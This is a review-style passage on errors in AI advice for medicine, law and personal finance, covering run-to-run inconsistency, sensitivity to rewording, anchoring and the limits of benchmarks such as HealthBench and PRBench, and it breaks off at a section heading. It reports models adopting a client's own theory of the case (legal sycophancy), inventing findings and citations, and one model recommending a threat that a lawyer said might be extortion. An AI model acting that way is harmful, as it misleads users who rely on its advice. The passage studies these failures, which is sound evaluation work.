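Models' answers vary more between runs when a question has no clear answer. In *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios*, Landon, Savage and colleagues put four hospital decisions to six models in spring 2025, five times each. One was whether a woman should restart her blood thinner soon after doctors had sealed a bleeding ulcer. GPT-o1 and Grok 3 each gave the minority answer in two of their five runs. According to *Applications of large language models in tumor boards*, an older version of ChatGPT did worse, giving fully consistent answers for only 32 percent of 362 breast cancer patients. Newer models seem more consistent, at least outside medicine. In *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*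 (2026), GPT 5.5 answered 97.0 percent of computer security questions consistently over ten runs and Claude 4.7 answered 92.2 percent, though the threshold for "consistent" was lenient.

The nearest clinical counterpart is disagreement between doctors, which can be wide. *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification* reports that when eight clinicians sorted 30 vignettes by heart risk, their agreement with the reference answers ranged from a kappa of 0.15 to 0.93. It is much harder to measure how often one doctor would give different answers to the same case, because doctors remember cases. DEER and the oncology-notes taxonomy have no category for this kind of inconsistency, since both classify one case or one answer at a time.

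Rewording can change a model's advice too, as NOHARM's altered cases also suggested. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, all now old, on cases rewritten to change the patient's gender or tone. The models had to decide whether the patient could stay at home, needed a visit or needed a test. The correct answer was the majority view of three physicians on the original case. Because some rewrites might have changed the medical content, the researchers also looked at only the cases where the physicians' majority answer stayed the same. On these, rewording lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by an average of 3.6 points and that of a small version of DeepSeek R1 by 14.2. The physicians' accuracy did not fall, but that comparison means little because the researchers had chosen cases where the physicians' majority answer did not change.

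### Elementary slips beside expert knowledge

Readers without medical training can catch some errors, even in a reply that otherwise reads like a specialist's. Peter Farag, a doctor of internal medicine, posted an example on LinkedIn after testing eight models in September 2025. *The Cough That Broke 12 LLMs* (Polevikov, 2026) gives the full prompt, which tells the model to act as a lung specialist and identify what triggered a patient's cough, asking questions until it is confident. The patient is a woman with asthma and recent weight gain who started coughing two months ago. At a routine check-up, she forgot to mention the cough and left with a diagnosis of high blood pressure and a prescription for enalapril.

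Enalapril is well known for causing a dry cough, but it couldn't have caused this woman's cough, which began before her first dose. All eight models still attributed the cough to the drug, and none asked a question. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes made this error even after concluding that "the cough began before she ever took the first dose". Some models told her to stop taking the drug, which would have left her blood pressure untreated.

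Farag repeated the test in March 2026 with 13 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right every time and Grok 4.20 some of the time. The other eleven, including ChatGPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, failed every time.

This is an informal test of a single case. Polevikov gives the number of runs only for Grok, and no doctors took the test. Farag's expected answer, "silent" reflux, in which stomach contents reach the throat without causing heartburn, is also debatable, because nothing in the prompt establishes it and asthma can cause a cough too. A model that answered "asthma" would have failed despite giving a defensible answer. Still, the test clearly shows that many models chose the one explanation that the prompt rules out.

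Polevikov calls this anchoring, but a salient distracting finding is a closer match because all the facts arrive in one message. That label is also incomplete. Norman's defence of readers who follow a distracting finding does not apply here, because the order of events shows that enalapril could not have started the cough. The error is a conflict with the question, which was also the most common label for GPT-5.2's wrong exam answers.

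### One error, many users

If a doctor wrongly blames a drug for a cough, the patient can ask another doctor. Suppose, for illustration, that each doctor is wrong in about 10 percent of such cases and that their errors are independent, although real doctors' errors are not fully so. Both doctors would then be wrong in about 1 percent of cases. If a model is wrong in about 10 percent of cases and always repeats its answer, asking it again does not lower the error rate. The closest clinical category is a system cause such as faulty equipment, since a badly calibrated laboratory instrument also gives every patient the same false reading.

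Asking a different model is only a limited check, because models can make the same mistakes. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a comparison on 2,133 vignettes in which models' errors were more similar to each other than to doctors' errors. *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026) lists critical points that all three models it tested missed in the same case. One concerned labetalol, a blood pressure drug used in pregnancy that can be dangerous for people with asthma.

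Agreement between models is a strong sign that a reference is real. In Naser's data, when at least three models named the same work, it existed 95.6 percent of the time, probably because models seldom invent the same paper. But agreement does not catch errors that the models share. All eight models in Farag's first test gave the same wrong answer, probably because they had all learned the same association between enalapril and coughing.

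Doctors who use a model may not stop its errors from spreading. Amoei and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which doctors who received incorrect AI recommendations lost 14 to 18 points of accuracy, despite 20 hours of training in using AI.

A company can also change the advice for all its users at once by updating the model. *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making* compared answers to 12 thyroid scenarios from April 2024 and March 2025. Gemini's answer had changed in seven, Copilot's in five and ChatGPT's in four. Some of the new answers were closer to the guidelines and others were further away, though a few of the changes may have been ordinary variation between runs. A company that finds a repeated error can also use an update to correct it for every user, which is not possible with a large group of doctors.

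### Fatigue, interruption and dislike

Some causes of human error have no clear counterpart in a model. Amoei and colleagues cite a survey of 6,695 physicians in which burnout and fatigue were each associated with self-reported major errors. A model does not tire over a shift. Its answers can get worse as a conversation grows longer, but this happens because text accumulates, and starting a new conversation removes that text. A new conversation also contains no record of a previous patient, which fits the absence of availability bias in Schmidt's experiments. A chatbot that carries information over from earlier conversations might behave differently.

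Alajaji's experiments suggested that interruption is a doubtful category even for doctors. A model does not lose track of its task between messages. If the user asks about something else halfway through, that question stays in the conversation as extra text, and any harm it causes would be better described as distraction.

Nothing suggests that ChatGPT disliked the disruptive patients in Schmidt's vignettes, although it did slightly worse on them. But a patient's manner also changes the wording of their account. When Gourabathina and colleagues made the account more emotional or colloquial, GPT-4o lost 10.1 points of accuracy and Qwen2.5-32B lost 15.9, while MedGemma-27B never lost more than 3.6 under any rewording. So a difficult patient could get worse advice because of their tone, even if the model doesn't dislike them.

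After rewording, the models often became more likely to recommend unnecessary care. An irritated doctor would probably do less for the patient, so the result may not resemble a doctor's dislike. Emotional patients are also not necessarily rude. To test rudeness separately, researchers could write the man's chest complaint in a calm version, an abusive version, and a calm version padded with irrelevant remarks to the length of the abusive one. If only the abusive version changed the advice, the patient's manner would matter in itself.

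### What to add to the scheme

Two of the four failures can be coded as new categories from a single transcript. The other two are properties of a model, visible only by comparing transcripts, so they belong in a separate record.

| Addition | What the coder looks for | Transcripts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | A finding, file or source that is not in the conversation, does not follow from it and cannot be found elsewhere | One |
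| Conflict with stated facts | A statement that cannot be true if what the user wrote is true | One |
| Inconsistency | Different recommended actions for the same facts | Several of the same case |
| Repeated error | The same wrong action across wordings and users | Many |

Coders need to separate fabrication from inference, a distinction that *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) draws for clinical notes. If a user mentions taking metformin, a reply that assumes diabetes is an inference, which may be wrong, while a reply that states a blood sugar reading the user never gave is a fabrication. Vohra's results also show that coders must read every part of the output, since a disclaimer in one field can accompany an invented diagnosis in another. Seifi and Seyfi's two specialists agreed well on invented references, with a kappa of 0.91, but rater agreement on invented findings still needs to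 be tested.

Conflict with stated facts is a kind of faulty synthesis, but it deserves its own code because a coder can check for it without judging the medicine. In the cough example, the coder only has to list the events in order and compare the list with the reply. *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025) already includes a related code that its AI auditor uses for replies that contradict themselves.

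To identify inconsistency, coders should compare recommended actions instead of scores. *Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) ran 50 tasks in a simulated medical record system five times each. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, placed at least one order for a test, drug or referral in 43 tasks when run at a setting that allows more varied output. Its orders differed between runs in all 43, and in 26 it placed orders in some runs but not others. The benchmark still gave every run the same failing mark in 22 of the 43.

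A model that makes the same error every time looks consistent, so measuring consistency does not reveal repeated errors. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) starts from mistakes that clinicians have confirmed and counts how often a model repeats each one when the case is reworded. To test whether doctors would catch such errors, Amoei and colleagues propose having a clinician and a model judge the same cases separately. In their invented example, the clinician is wrong in 9.5 percent of 1,000 cases and the model in 7.5 percent. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 0.7 percent of cases. In the example, both are wrong in 1.5 percent, so the doctor would miss about twice as many of the model's errors.

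## Legal and financial advice

Advisers in law and personal finance follow steps much like a doctor's and can fail at each one, although they have no physical examination to perform and usually no test that can settle the matter.

| Step | Example of a failure in law | Example of a failure in personal finance |
|---|---|---|
| Eliciting facts | Not asking which state the client lives in or when a deadline began | Not asking about debts or when the client will need the money |
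| Framing the problem | Explaining how to delay the forced sale of a house without asking what the owner can afford | Helping to choose a cryptocurrency when the client has expensive debt |
| Weighing | Treating the client's version of events as proven | Letting one answer about risk decide the whole portfolio |
| Recommending | Listing only some of the forms that an application needs | Suggesting an investment that the client cannot afford to lose |
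| Following up | Not saying what to do if court papers arrive | Not revising the plan when the client loses a job |

The physical examination and tests in the DEER scheme correspond roughly to reading documents, such as a lease or a bank statement. A chatbot is better placed here than in medicine because it can read documents the user uploads.

### An eviction notice without a date or a state

In an invented case, a tenant tells a chatbot that the landlord has given them a notice to move out, and asks how long they have. The tenant doesn't mention the date of the notice or the state. The chatbot replies that tenants usually have 30 days and suggests a polite letter asking for more time. In fact, the tenant had ten days to respond, and seven have passed.

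The first failure is in history-taking, because an ordinary question would have revealed both facts. Asking for a photo of the notice might have been even better, since the tenant may not know which details matter. Giving a time limit without these facts is premature closure. The advice also misjudges urgency, because the tenant could spend the remaining three days waiting for the landlord's answer. The reply doesn't mention legal aid and contains no safety-netting, such as what to do if court papers arrive.

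Anchoring would apply if the chatbot still said 30 days after the tenant added that the notice came a week ago and gave ten days.

A coder can find the missing questions and the premature answer in the transcript, but needs to know the law of the tenant's state to judge the urgency. A better reply would say that the time limit depends on the state and may be short. It would also ask for the state, the date and the stated reason, and tell the tenant to contact legal aid that day if the deadline is close.

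Chatbots sometimes assume a user's location. For *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5 whether shouting "I resign" during an argument counts as a resignation. The model began its answer by stating that it assumed the user was in California, which a user elsewhere could correct. The researchers are mostly at Berkeley and used a university web interface, so the model may have had some clue to their location.

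### Do chatbots ask clients for the facts?

Escher and colleagues tested 23 models on 65 scenarios based on court cases about people who practised law without a licence. The cases concerned immigration, bankruptcy, personal injury, foreclosure and family law, but not eviction. Each conversation had three requests, and half of conversations included the user's location. Of 26,910 replies, 58.4 percent contained legal advice, meaning they applied the law to the user's situation.

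This figure includes correct advice, so it is not an error rate. Models gave legal advice more often when they had the user's location, but the median difference was only 4.4 percentage points, so a missing location seldom stopped them. This suggests premature closure but doesn't establish it, because some replies may have stated how the answer varies between states, and some tasks may not depend on the state.

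Four lawyers then read ten conversations each. They found that chatbots in all three fields they covered did not ask for facts needed for a sound analysis. A personal injury lawyer noted that some models never asked people in car accidents about neurological injuries, although clients tend to "just focus on broken bones". The lawyers could see the researchers' label for each conversation, which may have influenced them, and no lawyer answered the same questions for comparison.

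*DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measured questioning more systematically. Legal experts wrote two versions of each of 461 Chinese and US court cases, one with what the client believed and one with what the court found. A language model played the client, using only the first version. The model being tested could interview the client for up to ten turns before writing a legal memo. Three AI judges then compared the memo with both versions.

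GPT-5.5 did best of 26 models, scoring 0.58 out of 1 for asking the questions that the experts considered necessary and 0.56 for legal reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.36 and 0.44. Newer models have surpassed both and may ask more of the necessary questions.

Models that gathered more information also reasoned better, with a correlation of 0.94. As in OncoRounds, the correlation does not show that asking more questions would improve a given model's reasoning. Part of it comes from the scoring method, because both scores depend on which facts appear in the memo.

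Zhang and colleagues provide stronger evidence by running every case with four kinds of client, who differed in manner but held the same beliefs. The models did worse with clients who were reluctant to talk or who deferred to the lawyer, mostly because they gathered less information. Clients who challenged the lawyer lowered performance much less. When one reluctant client gave evasive answers about a photo in an online report, Kimi K2.6 wrote a memo that treated the photo as identifiable and the report as fabricated, although the interview had established neither.

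Noticing that a fact is missing may be a different skill from asking for it. In *LexPilot* (2026), a test based on Chinese civil cases, a small legal model was relatively good at detecting omissions but worse than most general models at asking a useful question about them.

Scoring rules for questions also have to discourage needless ones. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on the further training of language models, describes a test in which a model receives a legal query with facts missing. The model gets credit for naming a missing fact, asking about it, or making its answer depend on it, so a good conditional answer does not count as a failure. The score, known as F2, combines recall (R, the share of missing facts that the model identified) with precision (P, the share of the gaps it named that matter):

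F2 = 5PR/(4P + R)

Suppose the eviction query lacks four facts: the state, the date, the reason for the notice, and whether court papers have arrived. A model that identifies three of them and adds two irrelevant ones has a recall of 0.75, a precision of 0.6 and a score of 0.71. A model that asks only about the state has perfect precision but a recall of 0.25, and scores 0.29. Missing a fact therefore lowers the score more than asking an unnecessary question does, and that weighting suits a problem with a short deadline.

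### Accepting the client's version

Clients often arrive with a theory of the case. In one of Zhang and colleagues' cases, an employee believed their employer had underpaid them by withholding performance pay. Claude Opus 4.6 covered 95 percent of the facts, and the interview supported everything in its memo. It still scored zero on the legal issues because it adopted the employee's theory without checking whether a contract or company policy promised that pay. Zhang and colleagues call this error legal sycophancy. The nearest clinical category is patient cueing.

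A client's question can also steer the advice without containing a false belief. In a study by Escher and colleagues, users asked chatbots how to stop the forced sale of their home. Several models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, recommended steps that would halt it, such as filing for bankruptcy. A foreclosure lawyer objected that the owner's finances matter most. A delay might help if it gives the owner time to sell the house for more, and some owners may qualify for an alternative to foreclosure. The chatbots answered the question correctly but did not find out what the owner needed.

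Llama 4 Scout made an error of commission when it recommended threatening to file a complaint with an insurance regulator, which a reviewing lawyer said might count as extortion. In immigration cases, two models made an error of omission by listing too few documents, which could lead the authorities to reject the application.

### Grading the finished advice

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai et al., 2025), from the company Scale AI, is the best-known test covering both fields. For this test, 182 professionals wrote 500 legal and 600 financial tasks, each with 10 to 30 grading criteria. A criterion is worth up to 10 points, or as few as −10 if it describes something harmful. An AI judge, o4-mini, decides which criteria an answer meets. On the hardest half of the tasks, the best models in 2025 scored 0.39 in finance and 0.37 in law.

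Scores have risen since then, but unevenly. Muse Spark 1.3 leads Scale AI's *PRBench Legal* leaderboard with 61.2 out of 100 on the full set of legal tasks. The best score in finance is 59.5, according to Scale AI. On the legal tasks, Claude Fable 5.2 and the much older GPT-5 both score 49.0, while GPT-6.2 Astra scores 43.1. GPT-6.2 Astra is unlikely to give worse legal advice than GPT-5, so the scores may depend partly on how a model writes. The judge model is also older and weaker than many of the models it grades.

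PRBench would probably not detect the tenant's problem. Akyürek and colleagues encouraged the professionals to hint at the relevant jurisdiction, which makes the answers easier to grade but means a model doesn't need to ask for it. Also, about half of the legal questions and three quarters of the financial ones are the kind an expert would ask, rather than a member of the public.

Low scores do not show that a human adviser would do better. In *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025), a human expert scored below every language model on a task about a consumer complaint. The study compared the models with only one expert on one scenario, but PRBench provides less of a comparison with humans.

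Earlier research on legal AI concentrated on invented or misdescribed sources. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and Surani, 2024) tested research tools that search legal documents before answering, some of which their makers had advertised as free of hallucinations. The tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters each hallucinated between 17 and 33 percent of the time. These figures are now out of date, and they concern products for lawyers. But the problem has persisted in court. A database cited by Escher and colleagues listed 2,199 cases involving AI hallucinations by October 2026. The lawyers in their study were more concerned about missing facts and the lack of a proper lawyer-client relationship than about hallucinations.

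### What people leave out about their money

In *AI Financial Advice* (2026), Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues asked 1,000 American adults to write to a chatbot for advice on spending and investing. Participants described their finances in an average of 43 words, and only 34 percent gave a dollar amount. The study then simulated people who followed GPT-5.2's advice every year from age 22. For each year, the researchers took a real request from someone in similar circumstances, updated any figures in it, and turned the model's advice into amounts to spend, save and invest.

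Most of this advice was sound. Nearly all the simulated people had more than $10,000 in savings by age 30, and they invested mainly in diversified funds. The model did worse when circumstances changed. After a job loss, people who followed its advice cut their spending sharply, even when they had enough savings to avoid doing so. The advice also let their investments drift from the intended mix as the market moved.

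A second version of the requests gave complete financial details and told the model to act as a professional adviser. Spending became steadier, but rebalancing did not improve. Missing information therefore does not explain the rebalancing problem. It may explain some of the unsteady spending, although the new instructions could also have helped. Results with the newer GPT-5.6 Terra were similar.

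The study provides little evidence on whether a chatbot would ask for the missing details, because the model had to answer a single message in at most 200 words. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that people with low financial literacy gave less information in the study, and that following the resulting advice left simulated users nearly $50,000 poorer by age 60.

*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) compares the effect of missing context about the user in finance and health. An AI judge rated the safety of advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on a seven-point scale, first without seeing a profile of the user and then with one. For highly vulnerable users, such as people with low incomes, debts and little support, the score fell from 5 to 3 in both fields. For moderately vulnerable users, it fell by about a point in health and hardly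 changed in finance. Including up to five personal details in the question did not close the gap between the two ratings for highly vulnerable users, even when professionals had chosen the most relevant details.

The result has the same weaknesses as the study of donated ChatGPT histories. The profile itself may make the judge rate more harshly, and no professional checked the ratings.

Sometimes the user's question includes the decisive fact. In one item in *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, a user with $12,000 in credit card debt at 24 percent interest wants to start investing in crypto. Interest on the debt is about $2,880 a year, and an investment would have to return more than 24 percent a year to beat repaying it. A reply fails if it mentions the debt but still lists crypto options. The item tests framing and the use of a known fact. None of these studies tests the harder case, in which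 the user has the same debt but does not mention it.

How sensible the advice looks also depends on the question asked. Choukhmane and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 favoured diversified funds, whereas Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026), in *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, found that AI recommended undiversified portfolios and chose stocks mainly by how much media attention the companies received. The findings probably differ because Carlin and colleagues collected stock recommendations, while the people in the other study asked how to invest their savings. A person who asks which stocks to buy may not be told that a fund would suit them better.

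### When one answer decides the portfolio

A model can also receive all the facts and use only one. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) gave GPT-4o and three versions of GPT-5.4 the profiles of 1,000 invented clients and asked for a portfolio for each. They varied age, income, savings and other characteristics almost independently, then estimated how much each helped predict the models' recommendations.

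In most of the models, the client's stated risk tolerance accounted for 57 to 88 percent of the predictive weight and income for very little. The full GPT-5.4 model spread the weight more widely. The researchers measured how far a single characteristic dominated by squaring each characteristic's share of the weight and adding the squares. Ten equally important characteristics would score 0.10 (10 × 0.1²), while one characteristic with 88 percent of the weight would contribute about 0.77 (0.88²) by itself. GPT-4o's recommendations for shares scored 0.78.

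Risk tolerance should strongly influence the recommended portfolio, and Ross and Lo accept that no single portfolio is correct. They argue only that one factor should not determine nearly all of the recommendation. That is reasonable, but the study has no standard for how much each fact should count, so it cannot show how many clients got bad advice.

Relying on this answer is also risky because it can change over time. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) reports that about four in ten people choose a different answer to one standard risk question a couple of years later.

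### Numbers that should not matter

Law and finance deal in numbers, so they allow tests of anchoring in its original, numerical sense. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) adapted an experiment in which experienced legal professionals gave different sentences depending on a dice roll. In the adapted version, an AI decision model called Jev received the sum of two dice and then a description of a shoplifting case. The sum changed Jev's average sentence. Yet Jev had correctly answered nine trick questions, designed to tempt people into a quick wrong answer, in all 500 attempts at each, so a model that resists one kind of reasoning error can evidently still make another.

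In a financial version, researchers gave AI models everything needed to value a stock and added that its price a year earlier had been $50. Auburn University's *Testing how AI makes investment related decisions* (2026) reports that the old price influenced the valuation. Newer models were less susceptible to it but more averse to losses. Norman's objection partly applies here, because an old price reflects what investors once thought the company was worth. The dice are a better test because they contain no information about the crime.

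*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) tested for anchoring in 2,430 ways, combining nine models with different instructions, anchors, questions and rules for handling unusual answers, to show how design choices can lead to different conclusions. A single experiment therefore cannot establish how strongly models anchor in general.

An irrelevant detail can also change a model's recommendation without changing its probability estimates. In *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, images unrelated to the payoffs changed the investment recommendations of GPT models up to GPT-5.4, although the models' stated probabilities stayed close to the correct ones. In the terms Hu and colleagues proposed for medicine, this looks like a poor policy rather than misplaced confidence.

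None of these experiments tests anchoring in the clinical sense, because no client supplies a decisive fact later.

### When is advice wrong?

Identifying a diagnostic error requires later evidence of what the patient had. In law, a court ruling can provide that evidence, and Zhang and colleagues used rulings this way. But a ruling may take years, another judge might have decided differently, and a case that settles never produces one. Published opinions, like autopsies, also cover only a selected sample of cases. Escher and colleagues cite evidence that people who draft court documents with AI get worse results, but those people may have had weaker cases to begin with.

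Financial outcomes depend even more on luck. Suppose that a sound portfolio loses money in 25 percent of years and a reckless one in 45 percent, and that equal numbers of people hold each. (These figures are invented.) Among those who lost money in a given year, the share with the sound portfolio is

25 ÷ (25 + 45) ≈ 36 percent

An investigator who treated every loss as the result of bad advice would be wrong about more than a third of them. Choukhmane and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the advice with an economic model of how people should save and spend over their lives. This standard is clear but depends on the model's assumptions.

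Disagreement among experts is another limit. When two experts judged whether answers met PRBench's criteria, their kappa was 0.589, about the same as for the DEER coders. They were applying criteria that someone else had written, so they might agree less on what to advise.

Medicine also has decades of autopsies, chart reviews and malpractice claims that show which errors are common. The court cases behind Escher and colleagues' test resemble malpractice claims, since they include only errors that someone took legal action over. Lawyers file complaints about unlicensed practice more often than consumers do, so the cases may not represent the errors that hurt clients most.

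The scheme therefore transfers best to failures that a reader can identify without waiting for the outcome. Experts must be able to agree in advance on which facts the advice requires, and they need a standard for the right answer that does not depend on luck. The tenant's deadline meets both conditions, but a choice between two reasonable portfolios lacks such a standard.

### Verdicts

The diagnostic error categories partly apply to legal advice. "Never asked for" has the best support. Zhang and colleagues defined it with a list of necessary questions, and legal experts agreed closely with the AI judges on whether a model had met the standards for its questions and legal analysis (kappa 0.85). Changing the client's manner also changed how much information the models gathered. The legal equivalent of patient cueing is clearly defined and has documented examples, but these studies did not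 vary the client's theory while keeping the facts the same. They also did not measure how often chatbots misjudge a legal deadline, stop searching after one plausible theory, or fail to explain what to do if the situation changes.

The scheme also partly applies to personal finance, but the evidence is narrower. "Never told" passes the definition test because researchers can list the details missing from a request. It passes the test of controlled change only tentatively, since the more complete requests that improved GPT-5.2's advice also contained new instructions. "Never used" describes Ross and Lo's results well, but it does not yet pass that test because there is no standard for how far the advice should move. Follow-up is largely untested. *ShiJianBench* (2026) evaluates investment advisers over long periods and gives credit to plans that state what should trigger a change, which is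 close to safety-netting. Choukhmane and colleagues' simulated clients returned every year, but GPT-5.2 had no memory of its earlier advice to them.

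## What current evaluations test and what they leave out

Most medical evaluations score only the chatbot's first reply, so they miss failures that happen later. Suppose the chatbot tells the man with the burning chest discomfort to see a doctor this week, and to call an ambulance if the discomfort comes on at rest. This is good advice and would earn full marks. Two days later, the discomfort comes on while he is watching television. He may have forgotten the advice about the ambulance, or he may return to the chatbot and persuade it that the pain is nothing.

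### HealthBench

OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025 to test open-ended health advice. It has 5,000 conversations, which OpenAI produced partly with language models and partly by asking people to look for weaknesses. Each conversation ends with a user's message, and the model being tested writes the reply. TechRound reports that 262 doctors from 60 countries worked on the test. They wrote separate grading criteria for each conversation, 48,562 criteria in all. The median conversation has 11, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026), a paper that introduces a Chinese benchmark.

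A reply earns up to 10 points for each criterion it meets, or loses points if the criterion describes something harmful. An AI judge, GPT-4.1, decides which criteria the reply meets. The score is the points earned divided by the points available.

In an invented example, a list of criteria for the man's first message might give 10 points for telling him to see a doctor soon, 8 for saying when to call an ambulance, 7 for asking what brings the discomfort on and 5 for plain language, and subtract 9 for telling him that it is only reflux. A reply that earns all the points except the 7 for the question scores 23 of 30, or 77 percent. If it also tells him that it is only reflux, it still scores 14, or 47 percent.

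*ClinConsensus* describes this scoring as compensatory, because strengths in one area make up for failures in another. Only the marks for individual criteria, not the total, show what went wrong. *GAPS* (2025), which introduces a rival benchmark, also objects that people set the weights by hand without tying them to medical evidence. This is a bigger problem for the total than for a finding that a particular piece of advice was missing.

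Scores on HealthBench have risen quickly. OpenAI reported 32.0 percent for GPT-4o and 67.2 percent for GPT-5 with thinking. On a subset of difficult conversations, the same two models scored 0 and 46.2 percent. When OpenAI used only criteria that at least two physicians had validated, GPT-4o already scored 88.7 percent, which left later models little room to improve.

### HealthBench Professional

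In April 2026 OpenAI published HealthBench Professional, a benchmark in which the users are clinicians. OpenMFM's review, *HealthBench Professional* (2026), describes how 190 physicians in 50 countries built the benchmark. One physician held a conversation with the chatbot, wrote the criteria and rated the conversation from 1 to 7. A second reviewed the case, and a final review resolved ambiguities. OpenAI then chose 525 tasks from 15,079 candidates, favouring difficult ones.

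Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, count 525 tasks, made up of 236 consultations about patients, 147 research questions and 142 writing tasks such as clinical notes. The tasks include the 191 adversarial queries that Handler and colleagues used.

Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. A reply also loses 1.47 points on the 100-point scale for every 500 characters beyond the first 2,000, so a reply of 4,000 characters loses about 6. The judge is GPT-5.4.

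In September 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported scores of 63.4 for GPT-6 Astra, 60.9 for Claude Fable 5, 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 58.1 for Claude Fable 5.1, 56.4 for Claude Opus 5 and 52.1 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models. OpenAI later revised Astra's HealthBench values because of a misconfiguration (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026), so the Astra score may also be out of date. Artificial Analysis' independent *Healthcare & Medical Index*, which uses a different test, ranks Claude Opus 5.5 first.

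The physicians who scored 43.7 had unlimited time and internet access but no AI. Their lower score does not mean that the models are that much better at advising on patients. OpenMFM breaks down the results for ChatGPT for Clinicians, a GPT-5.4 product that scored 59.0 overall. The product led the physicians by 32 points on writing tasks but by only 8 on consultations, and it did about as well as they did on difficult tasks from ordinary use.

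### Which failures each evaluation can detect

The table below covers the standard version of each evaluation. "Yes" means the failure can occur in the test and the score identifies it. "Partly" means the score shows only an effect of the failure, or reflects the failure only in cases that happen to cover it. "No" means the evaluation does not test for the failure. The triage vignettes are those from Mount Sinai.

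| Step or failure | Exam questions (MedQA) | HealthBench | HealthBench Professional | NOHARM | OncoRounds | Triage vignettes | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for missing facts | No | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | No | OncoRounds logs every request. HealthBench criteria can reward a question, but nobody answers it. The others supply the case. |
| Choosing tests | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | NOHARM rates each action. Some exam questions ask for the next test. |
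| Reaching the diagnosis | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | NOHARM scores actions, and triage vignettes score only urgency. |
| Judging urgency | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | HealthBench includes possible emergencies. OncoRounds has no urgency score. |
| Safety-netting | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | No | NOHARM counts advice about when to return as an action. |
| Acting on a later test result | No | No | No | No | Partly | No | OncoRounds releases results in stages, but the case follows the same course whatever the model recommends. |
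| Tracking a case over days | No | No | No | No | Partly | No | Only OncoRounds moves from a first visit to a hospital stay. |
| Whether the user understood and followed the advice | No | No | No | No | No | No | No patient receives the advice. |
| Using facts from earlier conversations | No | No | No | No | No | No | Each case stands alone. |
| Premature closure and search satisficing | No | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | No | OncoRounds lets the model decide when to stop, but does not mark when the evidence is sufficient. |
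| Anchoring | No | No | No | No | Partly | No | Only OncoRounds adds evidence after the model's own first diagnosis, and its grading gets stricter each round. |
| Distracting details and patient cueing | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | The vignettes add a friend's remark to otherwise identical cases. The others rarely isolate a misleading detail. |
| Omission and commission | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Exam and triage answers are single choices. OncoRounds scores a treatment plan but not other advice. |
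| Invented facts | No | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | HealthBench registers an invented fact only if a criterion covers it. |

Researchers have altered some of these tests to fill gaps. For example, Handler and colleagues removed the correct option from exam questions, and Srirag and colleagues presented triage conversations a few turns at a time.

Current evaluations give the least coverage to the categories that concern what happens after the reply. Single replies are easier to test because physicians can write the criteria in advance and every model can answer the same message. A second message is harder to prepare because it should depend on the first reply. If one model recommends hospital and another recommends an antacid to the same user, the two conversations will continue differently.

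A test can leave out the earlier part of a conversation even when the benchmark includes it. In 115 of the HealthBench Professional tasks, the clinician asks a follow-up question. Cruz and Rey-Blanco first tested their company's medical AI system with a program that passed on only the last message, which they describe as the standard method, so the system received a request for "a table" without its topic. The system scored 59.4 with this program and 66.0 after they passed on the whole conversation, although other repairs may explain part of the gain. Anyone who publishes a score should therefore report how much of the conversation the model saw.

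### Following a patient through a hospital stay

*CLINICALMC* (Hou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests how models handle a patient whose condition changes. The researchers divided 1,275 Chinese hospital records and 5,804 English case reports into stages, with an average of 3.4 stages per Chinese patient and 5.1 per English one. At each new stage, the model receives the latest complaint and examination, recommends tests, reassesses the patient and adjusts the treatment. It gives a final diagnosis at the end.

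The best models averaged about 50 percent on the English cases and 48 percent on the Chinese ones. A medical student who answered 100 sampled cases averaged 88 and 85 percent. The models included GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, which are far from the strongest today.

Treatment scores depend on overlap with the record, which is the number of treatments that appear in both plans divided by the number that appear in either. If the record contains three treatments and a model lists those three plus nine others, the overlap is

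3 ÷ 12 = 25 percent

On the English cases, Llama-3.3-70B's overlap fell from 10.9 percent at the first stage to 5.7 percent at later ones, and nearly all the other models also got worse. Hou and colleagues attribute the decline to the repeated tests and treatments that accumulate in a record. The student's overlap rose from 83 to 92 percent, so the later stages were not simply harder. But 92 percent is surprisingly high, since two good doctors often choose different treatments. Part of the gap between the student and the models may reflect how closely the student's answers followed the record's form.

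The main results also cannot show whether a model corrects its own mistakes. Before each step, the model received the correct answers to the earlier steps, so a wrong first diagnosis never carried over. Hou and colleagues let only three models build on their own answers, in a second version of the test. They also excluded patients who died, and the English set leaves out those who did not improve. Noticing a change might have mattered most for these patients.

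*InclusionMed* (2026) describes PhysicianBench, which tests another part of follow-up. A model works on 100 cases in a simulated record system, where it retrieves information, carries out actions and documents them. A program then checks whether the final record is correct. This could show whether a model that recommends a test also orders it, but the instructions come from a clinician rather than a patient at home.

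### When the user plays down the symptoms

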